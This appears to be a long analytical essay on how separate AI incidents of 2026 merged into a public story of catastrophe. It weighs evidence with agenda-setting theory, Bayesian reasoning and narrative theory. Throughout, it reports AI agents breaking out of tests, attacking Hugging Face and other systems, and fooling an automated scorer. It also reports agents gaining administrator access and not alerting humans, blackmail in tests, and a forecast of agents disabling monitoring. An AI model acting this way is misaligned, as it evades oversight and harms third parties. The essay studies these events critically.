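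The Hugging Face attack fits the description of a focusing event well, because lawmakers and newspaper readers learned on the same July day whose agents were responsible. But Birkland speaks only of "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will hold people's attention. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event rarely opens the way to a new policy, and that experience of the problem usually has to build up first. They are writing about legislation rather than public stories, but the seven weeks between the attack and the general alarm fit that pattern.

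What people do after an event matters too. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, compared natural disasters with industrial accidents and found that interest groups often work to expand or contain an issue afterwards.

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in 1988 that public attention is scarce. A newspaper or a parliament can deal with only so many problems at once, a limit they called its carrying capacity, and a problem needs fresh drama to keep its place. A passage quoted in *Celebrity status* describes their ranking: a few problems become celebrities, a larger number survive because professionals and activists keep them going, and most stay on the margins. The risk of human extinction from AI was in the middle group for years.

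Whether a series of incidents becomes one story depends partly on luck. Three Mile Island happened in a week with little other news, while METR's report on the speed of AI development came out during the American midterm elections. Climate scientists had struggled to interest the public in global warming until the extreme heat and drought of 1988. That summer gave people an experience to connect with what the scientists were saying, even though one hot summer is weak evidence about the climate.

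Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that most perceived crises in American life reflect a cycle of public interest and boredom more than real conditions. Hogwood (1985) lists the cycle's five stages in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*: a period before the public notices the problem, alarmed discovery, a realisation of what a solution would cost, a gradual loss of interest, and the period after interest has faded. September 2026 looks like the second stage. The cycle explains why alarm fades better than why it begins, and it can leave lasting changes. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act.

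A familiar plot and public alarm abroad are not always enough to make an issue a major story. Genetically modified crops had a ready plot in *Frankenstein* and alarmed many Europeans, yet the subject stayed fairly quiet in the United States. Nisbet (2006) examined 25 years of coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and suggests that the attention an issue gets depends partly on which kind of journalist covers it and how much space the opinion pages give it. In September 2026, AI coverage spread far beyond the technology pages. The *Wall Street Journal* article in the Hindustan Times mentions the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel, who wondered on television why people weren't taking the threat more seriously, and the singer Sheryl Crow, who asked how leaders could "choose their trillions over their own children".

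### Eight possible conditions

This history suggests eight conditions that might help separate AI incidents become one story of catastrophe.

1. The audience already knows a plot in which machines turn on people or escape their control.
2. At least two of the events are of a similar kind.
3. They happen, or become public, within a few months of each other.
4. The company or government at fault admits what happened.
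5. A witness gives something up in order to speak.
6. Organisations are ready to explain the events as steps towards catastrophe.
7. People have complaints about AI in their own lives, and somebody connects these with the events.
8. No other story explains the events more convincingly.

Seven AI cases provide a rough test.

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist abuse, so they were easier to cast as villains than the software was. Microsoft took Tay down within a day and apologised.

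In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and five days later a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in California, killing its driver. These deaths became part of one story about whether self-driving cars were ready for the road. Surveys by the motoring organisation AAA found that the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 to 73 per cent within months. But investigators of the Uber crash blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and the company's poor safety practices, and few people saw the two crashes as a first step towards machines taking control.

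The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did much more harm than any known incident of 2026. Tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. The officials chose whom to investigate partly by using an algorithm that took nationality into account. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax administration, warned her superiors in 2017, but they ignored her. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Dutch public saw it as a story about a cruel state that used the algorithm as one of its tools.

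In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and wanted to be alive. By the end of May, the open letter had appeared, Hinton had left Google, and the statement on extinction had come out. A story of catastrophe began to form, but by late 2024 YouGov found less concern about extinction.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in an invented office scenario, usually threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to stop him from replacing it. The behaviour resembled a film plot, although the engineer was fictional. A month later the company reported similar blackmail by other developers' models.

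The last two cases are July 2026 considered alone and September 2026 together with the summer's incidents. In the table, "yes" counts as one point and "part" as half a point.

| Condition | Tay, 2016 | Uber, 2018 | Dutch scandal | Bing and the statement, 2023 | Blackmail tests, 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known plot | Part | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
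| Similar events | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Close in time | No | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Admission of fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Witness who pays a price | No | No | Part | Part | No | No | Yes |
| Organisations ready | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyday complaints | Part | Part | Yes | Part | No | Part | Yes |
| No stronger rival | No | No | No | Part | Part | Part | Part |
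| Total | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Did a catastrophe story form? | No | No | No | Briefly | No | In part | Yes |

The totals roughly follow the outcomes, but that is weak evidence for the conditions. Anyone choosing them after September 2026 already knows which case has to score highest, and many of the scores could reasonably be half a point higher or lower. The row on rival stories is also close to circular, because the usual evidence that a rival was weaker is that it lost. The table also leaves out series of incidents that got too little coverage for anyone to remember, which would be the best examples of a story failing to form.

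Admission of fault can't explain why only some series of incidents became one story, since it was present in all seven cases. It may still be necessary, and a case in which a company denied everything would be a better test of that.

The Dutch scandal shows that events can combine into a powerful story that isn't about AI catastrophe. It scores 4 out of 5 on similarity, closeness in time, admission of fault, a witness and everyday complaints, slightly more than July 2026. But it lacked the plot and the organisations, and it had a rival story. These three factors seem to influence which story people tell more than whether they tell one.

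The blackmail tests score almost as high as July 2026, although the public reacted much less to them. An obvious explanation is that July 2026 had a real victim, Hugging Face. Having a real victim could be a ninth condition on the list, but it is always easy to make a list fit results that are already known.

Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, and the table has only seven cases, so it can't show which conditions matter most. The most useful comparison is between July and September 2026, because the technology, the companies and most of the people involved were the same. In the table, the two months differ only in the witness and the everyday complaints, but by September more companies had also admitted break-ins, METR had described the 700 attackers, and Coxon had given the story an ending and a date.

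An earlier resignation received plenty of press coverage, but no general alarm followed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. There had been no recent break-ins at the time. In July 2026 there were break-ins but no such witness, and they had a limited effect. The alarm spread when both were present. This suggests that the witness and the incidents strengthened each other, though three cases could fit that idea by chance.

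Prepared organisations had a simpler advantage in September, because they could say they had predicted what happened. That week, an ex-girlfriend wrote to Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research: "It's exactly what you've been saying for years."

### The race as a rival story

Before 2026, the most familiar story about AI may have been that of a race. In *Contending Frames*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million American news items from 2012 to 2020 for four frames.

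| Frame | What it describes | Uses, 2012 to 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | Machines replace human labour | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI creates enormous wealth | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | Weapons choose targets without human supervision | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was clearly the most common of the four frames, but only 2.6 per cent of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI used any of them. The software looked for words such as "battle" and "rivalry" near a mention of AI, so it could count an article about Google and Amazon as well as one about China.

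About 30 per cent of the uses (509 of 1,702) came not from journalism but from three services that distribute press releases, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire. In the *New York Times*, the Killer Robots frame was slightly more common than Competition, with 121 uses against 105. Killer Robots is the frame closest to the catastrophe story, and its search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity".

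The Killer Robots frame also shows how much a story may depend on the people who promote it. Its share of AI articles peaked in 2015, when a campaign to ban such weapons was very active and the frame was almost as common as Competition. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four frames.

The story of a race with China still had wealthy supporters in 2026, but it explained that summer's events poorly. AI agents from American companies had broken into other organisations during tests, and no foreign government was involved. The race can also be part of the catastrophe story, as the reason companies take risks. People who fear China can cite it to argue against slowing down, while those who fear AI can cite it to argue for an agreement between rivals. Counting each article under only one of the two frames would miss this overlap.

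### Outside the United States

The catastrophe story reached many countries, but there is much less evidence that it formed independently in any of them.

Allaham and colleagues compared press coverage in six countries up to October 2024 and found that failures and safety problems of AI systems were not a leading category in any of them. The shares were highest in Israel, at 21.4 per cent of sampled articles, and the United States, at 20 per cent. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets were more likely to describe such risks as extinction or loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about weak safeguards. By the autumn of 2026, however, Democrats were more worried about extinction than Republicans were, so voters don't necessarily keep the framing that their side's newspapers once used.

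Public First's September poll got similar answers in all six countries it covered. But nobody had asked people there the same question in June, so the answers could reflect the American news, local events or a much older fear. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 translated an American essay, and Nigeria's Tribune Online published a list of incidents much like the American ones. It seems more likely that these outlets took the story from American coverage than that they reached the same conclusion separately.

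Britain comes closest to having its own version of the story. Its AI Security Institute ran the test in which Mythos 5 invented identities. The prime minister read the institute's warning aloud in Parliament and linked it to an attack on a British government department. Australia and Canada also had local incidents, but researchers or officials disclosed them only after the American story had taken shape.

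The history of nuclear power gives a reason to expect countries to react differently to the same AI incidents. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* reports that European reactions to Chernobyl in 1986 were unrelated to how much harm the radiation did in each country. Support for nuclear power was similar in France and West Germany, but the German anti-nuclear movement found an ally in the new Green Party, while the French movement had no such ally and failed to stop new reactors. After Fukushima in 2011, opposition rose in much of the world, but the rise was brief in France, which depends on nuclear power more than any other country. The post is based on about 50 hours of work and describes itself as weak evidence about AI. If AI follows the same pattern, the break-ins of 2026 could lead to strict laws in one country and almost none in another, depending on which parties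 adopt the story and how much each economy relies on AI.

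## When are separate incidents evidence of one danger?

Whether separate incidents are evidence of one danger depends on their causes, not on the conditions that helped the incidents of 2026 become one story. Two pairs of air disasters illustrate this. In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a control program repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. In March and July 2014, Malaysia Airlines lost two Boeing 777s. One disappeared, probably over the southern Indian Ocean, and a missile hit the other over eastern Ukraine. In each pair, the aircraft were the same type and were lost within five months of each other, and the Malaysian pair also belonged to the same airline. But only the 737 MAX crashes had a common cause, which made them evidence of one danger.

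### Cause, kind and label

When incidents share a cause, as the 737 MAX crashes did, we can predict that any other aircraft with the same flight-control software is at risk until somebody fixes it. Other incidents are of the same kind but have different causes. One plane may overrun a runway because of ice and another because its pilot landed too fast, but a longer runway might help with both. Incidents that share only a label, such as "Malaysia Airlines disaster", give us no basis for predicting the next one.

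Events called "AI incidents" often have little in common beyond the label. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025, including patrol robots that warded off homeless people and a helpline chatbot that told people with eating disorders to diet. The database was inspired by aviation's, which rely on specialist investigators, but it relies on news reports. Critics say these reports rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. Without that detail, readers often can't tell whether two incidents have the same cause.

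Futrelle's comparison with cockroaches depends on a shared cause. Cockroaches breed and live together, so seeing one suggests an infestation. An escaped agent suggests there are others only if something similar is wrong elsewhere.

### How much five incidents prove

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a reader wonders whether AI companies share a weakness in containing their agents. She starts with odds of 1 to 4 that they do, which is a probability of 20 per cent. She also thinks that any particular incident is three times likelier if they share the weakness than if they don't. Each independent incident then multiplies her odds by three, so after five of them:

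odds = 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243/4, or about 61 to 1

She is now 98 per cent sure. Then she learns that four of the five incidents came from one mistake by one supplier. That leaves two independent pieces of evidence:

odds = 1/4 × 3 × 3 = 9/4, or 9 to 4

Her probability falls to 69 per cent, although every report she read was accurate. "Independent" here means that once she knows whether the companies share the weakness, hearing about one incident doesn't change how likely she thinks another is. Four break-ins caused by one mistake aren't independent, because anyone who knows about the mistake expects all four.

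In practice, a repeated incident usually adds some evidence. If the same mistake exposes models from four developers and all four misbehave, the repetition tells us something about the models. It might multiply the odds by 1.2 instead of three.

Some events don't change the odds, no matter how many of them occur. Protests against surveillance cameras, which the *Wall Street Journal* linked to the Hugging Face attack, are just as likely whether or not AI companies can contain their agents.

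### Incidents that somebody went looking for

The factor of three also depends on how an incident came to light. Hugging Face noticed without being asked to look that someone had broken into its systems, while Anthropic found its incidents by searching old test runs.

A large enough search will find a break-in whether or not the industry shares a weakness. Suppose a company reviews so many runs that it should expect six break-ins if the weakness is shared and two if it isn't. If break-ins occur at random, the company will find at least one 99.8 per cent of the time in the first case and 86 per cent of the time in the second. Learning only that the company found a break-in should therefore multiply a reader's odds that the weakness is shared by about 1.15.

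The exact number found is more informative. If the company reports three break-ins, the reader should roughly halve her odds, because three is more likely when the expected number is two than when it is six. So a search can find real, alarming incidents and still be a reason to worry less. Anthropic published how many runs it had reviewed, which makes this kind of reasoning possible, but nobody had said beforehand how many break-ins to expect.

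Incidents that come to light without anyone looking for them have a different bias. They tend to be large or clumsy, since quiet ones stay hidden, so they are a poor guide to the typical incident.

### One contractor and four companies

The Hugging Face attack and the break-ins during outside tests at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google make five incidents if counted by company. But the testing firm Irregular was involved in all four outside cases. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July and that they then disclosed it separately. She concludes that the pattern was "substantially one problem at one supplier".

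Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which a model had to help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers had made up the company's name, but it matched a real web domain, and the test environment was connected to the internet. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model attacked the real domain. Irregular says the later disclosures all go back to this scenario and are "not materially separate incidents".

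Irregular has an obvious interest in having the incidents counted as one. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Only one of Anthropic's three original incidents involved the matching name. In another, a model attacked through the Python Package Index, a public code repository. In the third, a model scanned thousands of targets before it broke into one. An open internet connection made all three possible, but it doesn't explain why the models took such different routes.

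Some accounts made the opposite mistake and grouped together incidents that should have been kept separate. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* said every incident revealed so far had involved Irregular's test environment. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) correctly calls the common thread "narrower than it initially appears", since Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face attack. An earlier article in The Record also treats the British test of Mythos 5, in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, as separate from the other incidents.

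The agents therefore reached the outside world in at least three ways. OpenAI's agents broke out, Irregular left a connection open by mistake, and the British testers provided one on purpose. These incidents are of the same kind because in each, an agent acted against real people or systems during a security test. Three independent pieces of evidence would raise the reader's odds from 1:4 to about 7:1.

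The shared contractor makes the number of incidents weaker evidence of one danger, but it is also direct evidence of a shared weakness in containment, however the incidents are counted. Four companies depended on that contractor, and agents from at least one of them were getting into strangers' systems for about three months before anyone noticed.

Other evidence doesn't depend on counting incidents. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that every model in a cybersecurity study by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to cheat at least sometimes. It also quotes Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, saying that no laboratory has a robust solution. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* warned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".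 That was reasonable when only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but by September the case for a shared containment problem was strong.

It is less clear how much of the problem lies in the models. Irregular's report says the real domain was so poorly secured that most advanced models could easily break into it, and that the incident reveals nothing notable about any of them. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, sounded more worried in The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, where he said the models had made the original error worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

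### Do small failures predict large ones?

Most of the incidents did little damage, so their value as evidence of a larger danger depends largely on whether small failures are signs of large ones. Safety researchers have argued about this for almost a century.

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw these figures as a triangle, and many have concluded that preventing small accidents will prevent a proportionate share of the serious ones.

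Critics, including the safety engineer Fred Manuele, point out that Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check the ratio. They also argue that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. A low rate of injuries such as twisted ankles doesn't show whether a distillation tower is about to overflow.

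Heinrich's triangle is therefore useful only where the small and large accidents share causes. The break-ins of 2026 are good evidence that more damaging break-ins could happen, because a similar agent with a similar opening might reach a hospital or a bank. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police adds very little to the evidence that AI could take over. A ratio like Heinrich's also can't show how bad the worst accident would be, because he took his figures from ordinary workplaces.

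The sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into British disasters for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that disasters usually have an "incubation period", in which warning signs build up but people in the organisation overlook or misread them because the signs conflict with their beliefs about its safety. One of his cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Heaps on the same mountainside had slid in 1944 and 1963, and local people had complained about the danger to the school. The earlier slides were strong evidence of that danger because they had much the same cause, waste piled on wet ground above the village.

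However, Turner started with disasters and looked backwards. There is no inquiry when a heap doesn't slide into a school, so his method can't show how often similar warnings come to nothing. Before an AI disaster, it would likewise be hard to know that an incubation period had begun, though it would be easy to find one afterwards.

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, focuses less on warnings than on how a system is built. It argues that major accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. In such systems, several faults that are harmless on their own can combine into a disaster, so a company could fix every fault it has seen and still be surprised by a new combination.

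The Hugging Face attack was complex in Perrow's sense, because agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. It was less clearly tightly coupled, since Hugging Face's service kept running. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged Perrow's pessimism. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents, partly because their staff report small failures and take them seriously.

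### Halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra said the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She was describing how far it had gone toward a takeover, starting from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers. Her figure is easy to misread as the probability of a takeover.

According to Platformer, the investigation changed her understanding of what the agents were doing. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer so they could fool it. Some ended their own runs early to help the rest. The investigators found three to six agents that had briefly considered alerting a human, and none that did.

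Cotra argues that another jump of this size in agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She expects them to be capable of this within about six months, by early 2027. They might then recruit newer models and disable the monitoring that would expose them. OpenAI reported that between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of its own research clusters, which gives her argument some support.

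Sceptics see an ordinary engineering failure. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, argues that OpenAI turned down its own safeguards and set up its containment badly, and that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, agrees in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, saying that basic precautions could have prevented the attack.

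Klonick, a law professor, wrote on 29 July, four weeks before the investigators described the agents' message boards and teamwork. Her image of an open door also fits Irregular's mistake better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards, as she argued, but also that they got round the controls meant to keep them offline.

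Cotra's argument has a weakness too. She compares typical cheating from early in the year with the worst known incident of the summer, and two points don't establish a trend. The number of agents involved also depended partly on how many OpenAI was running at once.

Both sides could be right about July. Better engineering might have stopped these agents, and agents that behave like them might later get past better engineering. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. As in the dispute over July, the opposing sides rarely disagreed about present facts, but they did disagree about forecasts and about what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on the current state of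 the technology. They differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The study covers one podcast and only the reasons people gave aloud, but it suggests that another incident like July's would not bring Cotra and Klonick much closer to agreement. Evidence about whether containment is improving faster than agents' ability to defeat it would be more useful.

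The same incidents are therefore much weaker evidence of a coming takeover than of a containment problem. Badly sealed tests would lead to break-ins whether agents eventually take over or companies learn to seal the tests. If a break-in is only 1.2 times as likely in the first case as in the second, three independent break-ins raise the probability of a takeover from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. An incident can also make a takeover less likely if it prompts precautions, as the July attack did at OpenAI.

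### From a break-in to extinction

An argument that AI could cause human extinction has to explain more than an argument that it could take over. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the route to extinction into steps and insist that each needs its own evidence. The table applies a shortened version of their sequence to events in the summer of 2026.

| Step | What happened in 2026 | What an extinction claim still has to explain |
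|---|---|---|
| Agents cause real effects that nobody authorised | They broke into Hugging Face and several other organisations | Nothing more |
| The effects spread widely | They reached dozens of servers at Hugging Face and a research cluster at OpenAI | How agents would gain control of systems across many organisations |
| People fail to stop them | Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it within days | How agents would stay hidden, or keep running after people tried to shut them down |
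| The harm becomes a catastrophe for civilisation | No escaped agent is known to have killed anyone | What would kill people on that scale |
| Nobody survives | Nothing comparable | Why the harm would reach every scattered population, and why none could adapt |

The cryptographer Matthew Green describes one way the effects could spread. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he imagines replacing the shared package store with email and workplace chat, and OpenAI's test runs with many people's personal agents. He writes that the result has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. This is a plausible mechanism for the second step, but it doesn't address the last three.

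Small differences of opinion about each step lead to very different conclusions. Someone who gives each of the four remaining steps a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a 6 per cent chance of extinction by this route. Someone who gives each of them 90 per cent gets 66 per cent. The steps are not independent, because agents clever enough to stay hidden would probably also be better at whatever came next. Adding more steps can also make any outcome look improbable. People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately, without any agent escaping.

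Sienicki and Sienicki also consider an outcome that requires no attack. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they permanently lost the ability to take them back, even if everyone remained alive and prosperous. Counting break-ins is almost no help in judging that danger. Better evidence would be how much authority companies and governments are delegating, and whether they could still manage without the systems.

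## Does the shared story distort the events or usefully simplify them?

A story can describe every incident correctly and still mislead people about what the incidents have in common. It can also leave out most of the technical detail and still give a fair idea of the danger. All stories simplify, so the amount left out is a poor measure of distortion. Historians and philosophers have argued for half a century about what makes a story true to the events it describes, and their answers suggest better measures.

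### Does the plot belong to the events or the teller?

The philosopher Louis Mink wrote in 1970 that stories are "not lived but told", because life has no beginnings, middles or ends. People in Prague in 1618 saw a revolt, and nobody could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun. Similarly, people who read about the Hugging Face break-in on 16 July 2026 couldn't have known that it was the first episode of a longer story.

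The historian Hayden White developed a similar view in *Metahistory* (1973). According to *Stories About History* (2002), an essay on history teaching, White held that historians turn a sequence of events into a story by giving it one of four kinds of plot: romance, comedy, tragedy or satire. The events of 2026 would fit any of them. They could be a romance about a researcher who defies his employers, a comedy of mishaps that ends with better tests, a tragedy about clever people ruined by ambition, or a satire on companies that say they are building a superintelligence but leave it connected to the internet.

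In *Interpretation, History, and Narrative* (2010, first published in 1990), the philosopher Noël Carroll argues against what he describes as one of the most common views in his field, that every history contains some fiction because the teller supplies the plot. A map leaves out nearly everything about a city without being fiction. A historian who links an assassination to a war is claiming that one helped cause the other, and evidence can support or refute that claim. White himself later accepted that the facts rule out some plots, such as a comedy about the Third Reich told as literal truth.

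The same facts may still fit several plots. *A Place for Stories* (Cronon, 2016), an essay first published in 1992, compares two histories of the Dust Bowl, the dust storms that ruined farms on the American plains in the 1930s. Paul Bonnifield describes hardy people coming through a natural disaster, while Donald Worster describes farmers causing the disaster by ploughing up the grassland for profit. Cronon points out that both historians had the same materials and described broadly the same events, yet one tells a story of improvement and the other a story of decline.

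He still thought some stories were better than others. A history of steady progress on the plains that never mentioned the dust storms would be suspect. A story must also make ecological sense, so Worster's holds up only if soil really does blow away once farmers have ploughed it. And it has to survive criticism from readers and other historians.

### Four checks

These arguments suggest two questions to ask about a story of AI incidents. Like the frames Entman described, stories about harm also blame somebody and imply a remedy, which suggests two more questions.

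1. Are the parts accurate, and does the story leave out anything that would change the picture?
2. Are the links between the parts real?
3. Does the story hold the right people responsible?
4. Would the action it suggests deal with the causes?

Mistakes about the parts, such as Futrelle's figure of 1,200 attackers, are the easiest to correct. Most of the serious objections to the catastrophe story are about the other three questions.

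### One word for many complaints

Luccioni and LaCroix object that protests against "AI" combine complaints about different things. They describe posters showing killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and others vandalised Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with graffiti about burning data centres. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could escape human control, so he and the vandals might agree on a lot.

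Promoters of AI use the word just as loosely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told an interviewer in 2026 that people would be using much more fossil fuel in four or five years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". His argument credits one kind of software with the benefits of another. Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate research are mostly small predictive models, while the large language models behind the building boom have done little for the climate.

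Some of the combined complaints do have a real link, however. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, suggests that most people see AI as part of a set of changes that others have imposed on them and that make life more pressured and less stable. Forty-two per cent thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. Someone who objects to a data centre, a surveillance camera and an escaped agent because nobody asked the public about any of them is being consistent. But this links the complaints to the companies and governments that make the decisions, and doesn't make the camera a step towards human extinction.

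*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI could also contribute to a catastrophe by making other dangers worse. For example, a government would find it harder to contain a pandemic if false images and automated propaganda had destroyed people's trust in official advice. The paper is meant as a first step and doesn't estimate how likely such effects are. Readers who expect a catastrophe to involve an escaped machine might overlook this kind, which doesn't require one.

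### The machine as culprit

A story about a rogue machine can also divert attention from the people who built and tested it. Luccioni and LaCroix make this complaint about the Hugging Face attack, and argue that existing rules on cybersecurity and product safety could have covered OpenAI's failures. Navaroli similarly argues in her Columbia Journalism Review column that companies that describe their products as if they were people avoid accountability for flaws that human designers introduced.

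Naming the company may not be enough to hold it responsible. Richards and colleagues studied the responses to 962 incidents and found that many of those in which a large technology company had both built and used the system drew few or no formal responses. Demand for a response and for new laws was greatest after incidents whose makers were unknown, mostly deepfakes. Since the AI Incident Database began recording official responses in 2023, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have had one. The sample is skewed towards incidents that made the news, and some companies may have responded without the database's editors noticing.

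By that standard, OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack was unusually extensive. It published an investigation, let outsiders write a 91-page report and twice suspended training. It may have done more because Hugging Face is an organisation, since Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do. Public alarm may also have helped, though OpenAI first suspended training before the alarm of September.

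People can also misplace responsibility without blaming a machine. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and decided that the company wasn't criminally liable. Macrae's later study of the crash, which Richards and colleagues cite, identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. The July attack probably had several human causes too. Someone at OpenAI decided to reduce the models' safeguards, someone trusted the barrier around the test, and nobody stopped hundreds of agents from exchanging messages.

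Calling an agent dangerous does not excuse its owner, either. Under an old rule of English and American law, the keeper of a tiger is liable if it escapes and hurts someone, however good the cage was. Courts may not apply that rule to software, but the reasoning is sound. The more harm an agent could do by itself, the more care its developer owes everyone else. Coxon and Futrelle both described AI as a grave danger and blamed the companies for it. The objection applies much better to headlines that mention only "rogue AI" and no company.

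### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how society judges extreme risks, quotes this editorial and disputes it. The complaint depends on a chain of causes, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each part. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, which attracts investment, which draws attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did attract investment, people might still deal with present harms, which companies have reason to worry about because they damage their brands.

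The best test of the idea is three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. Between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people through an online survey company, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

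Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

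| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The significance labels are adjusted for the number of comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold chance alone would make three or four of them look true even if none were. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May suggests a distraction, but it just missed significance and didn't recur in a larger experiment in June. The other five changes were all increases, four of them too small to distinguish from chance.

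Hoes summed up the result cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating the finding as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from months of news about escaping agents.

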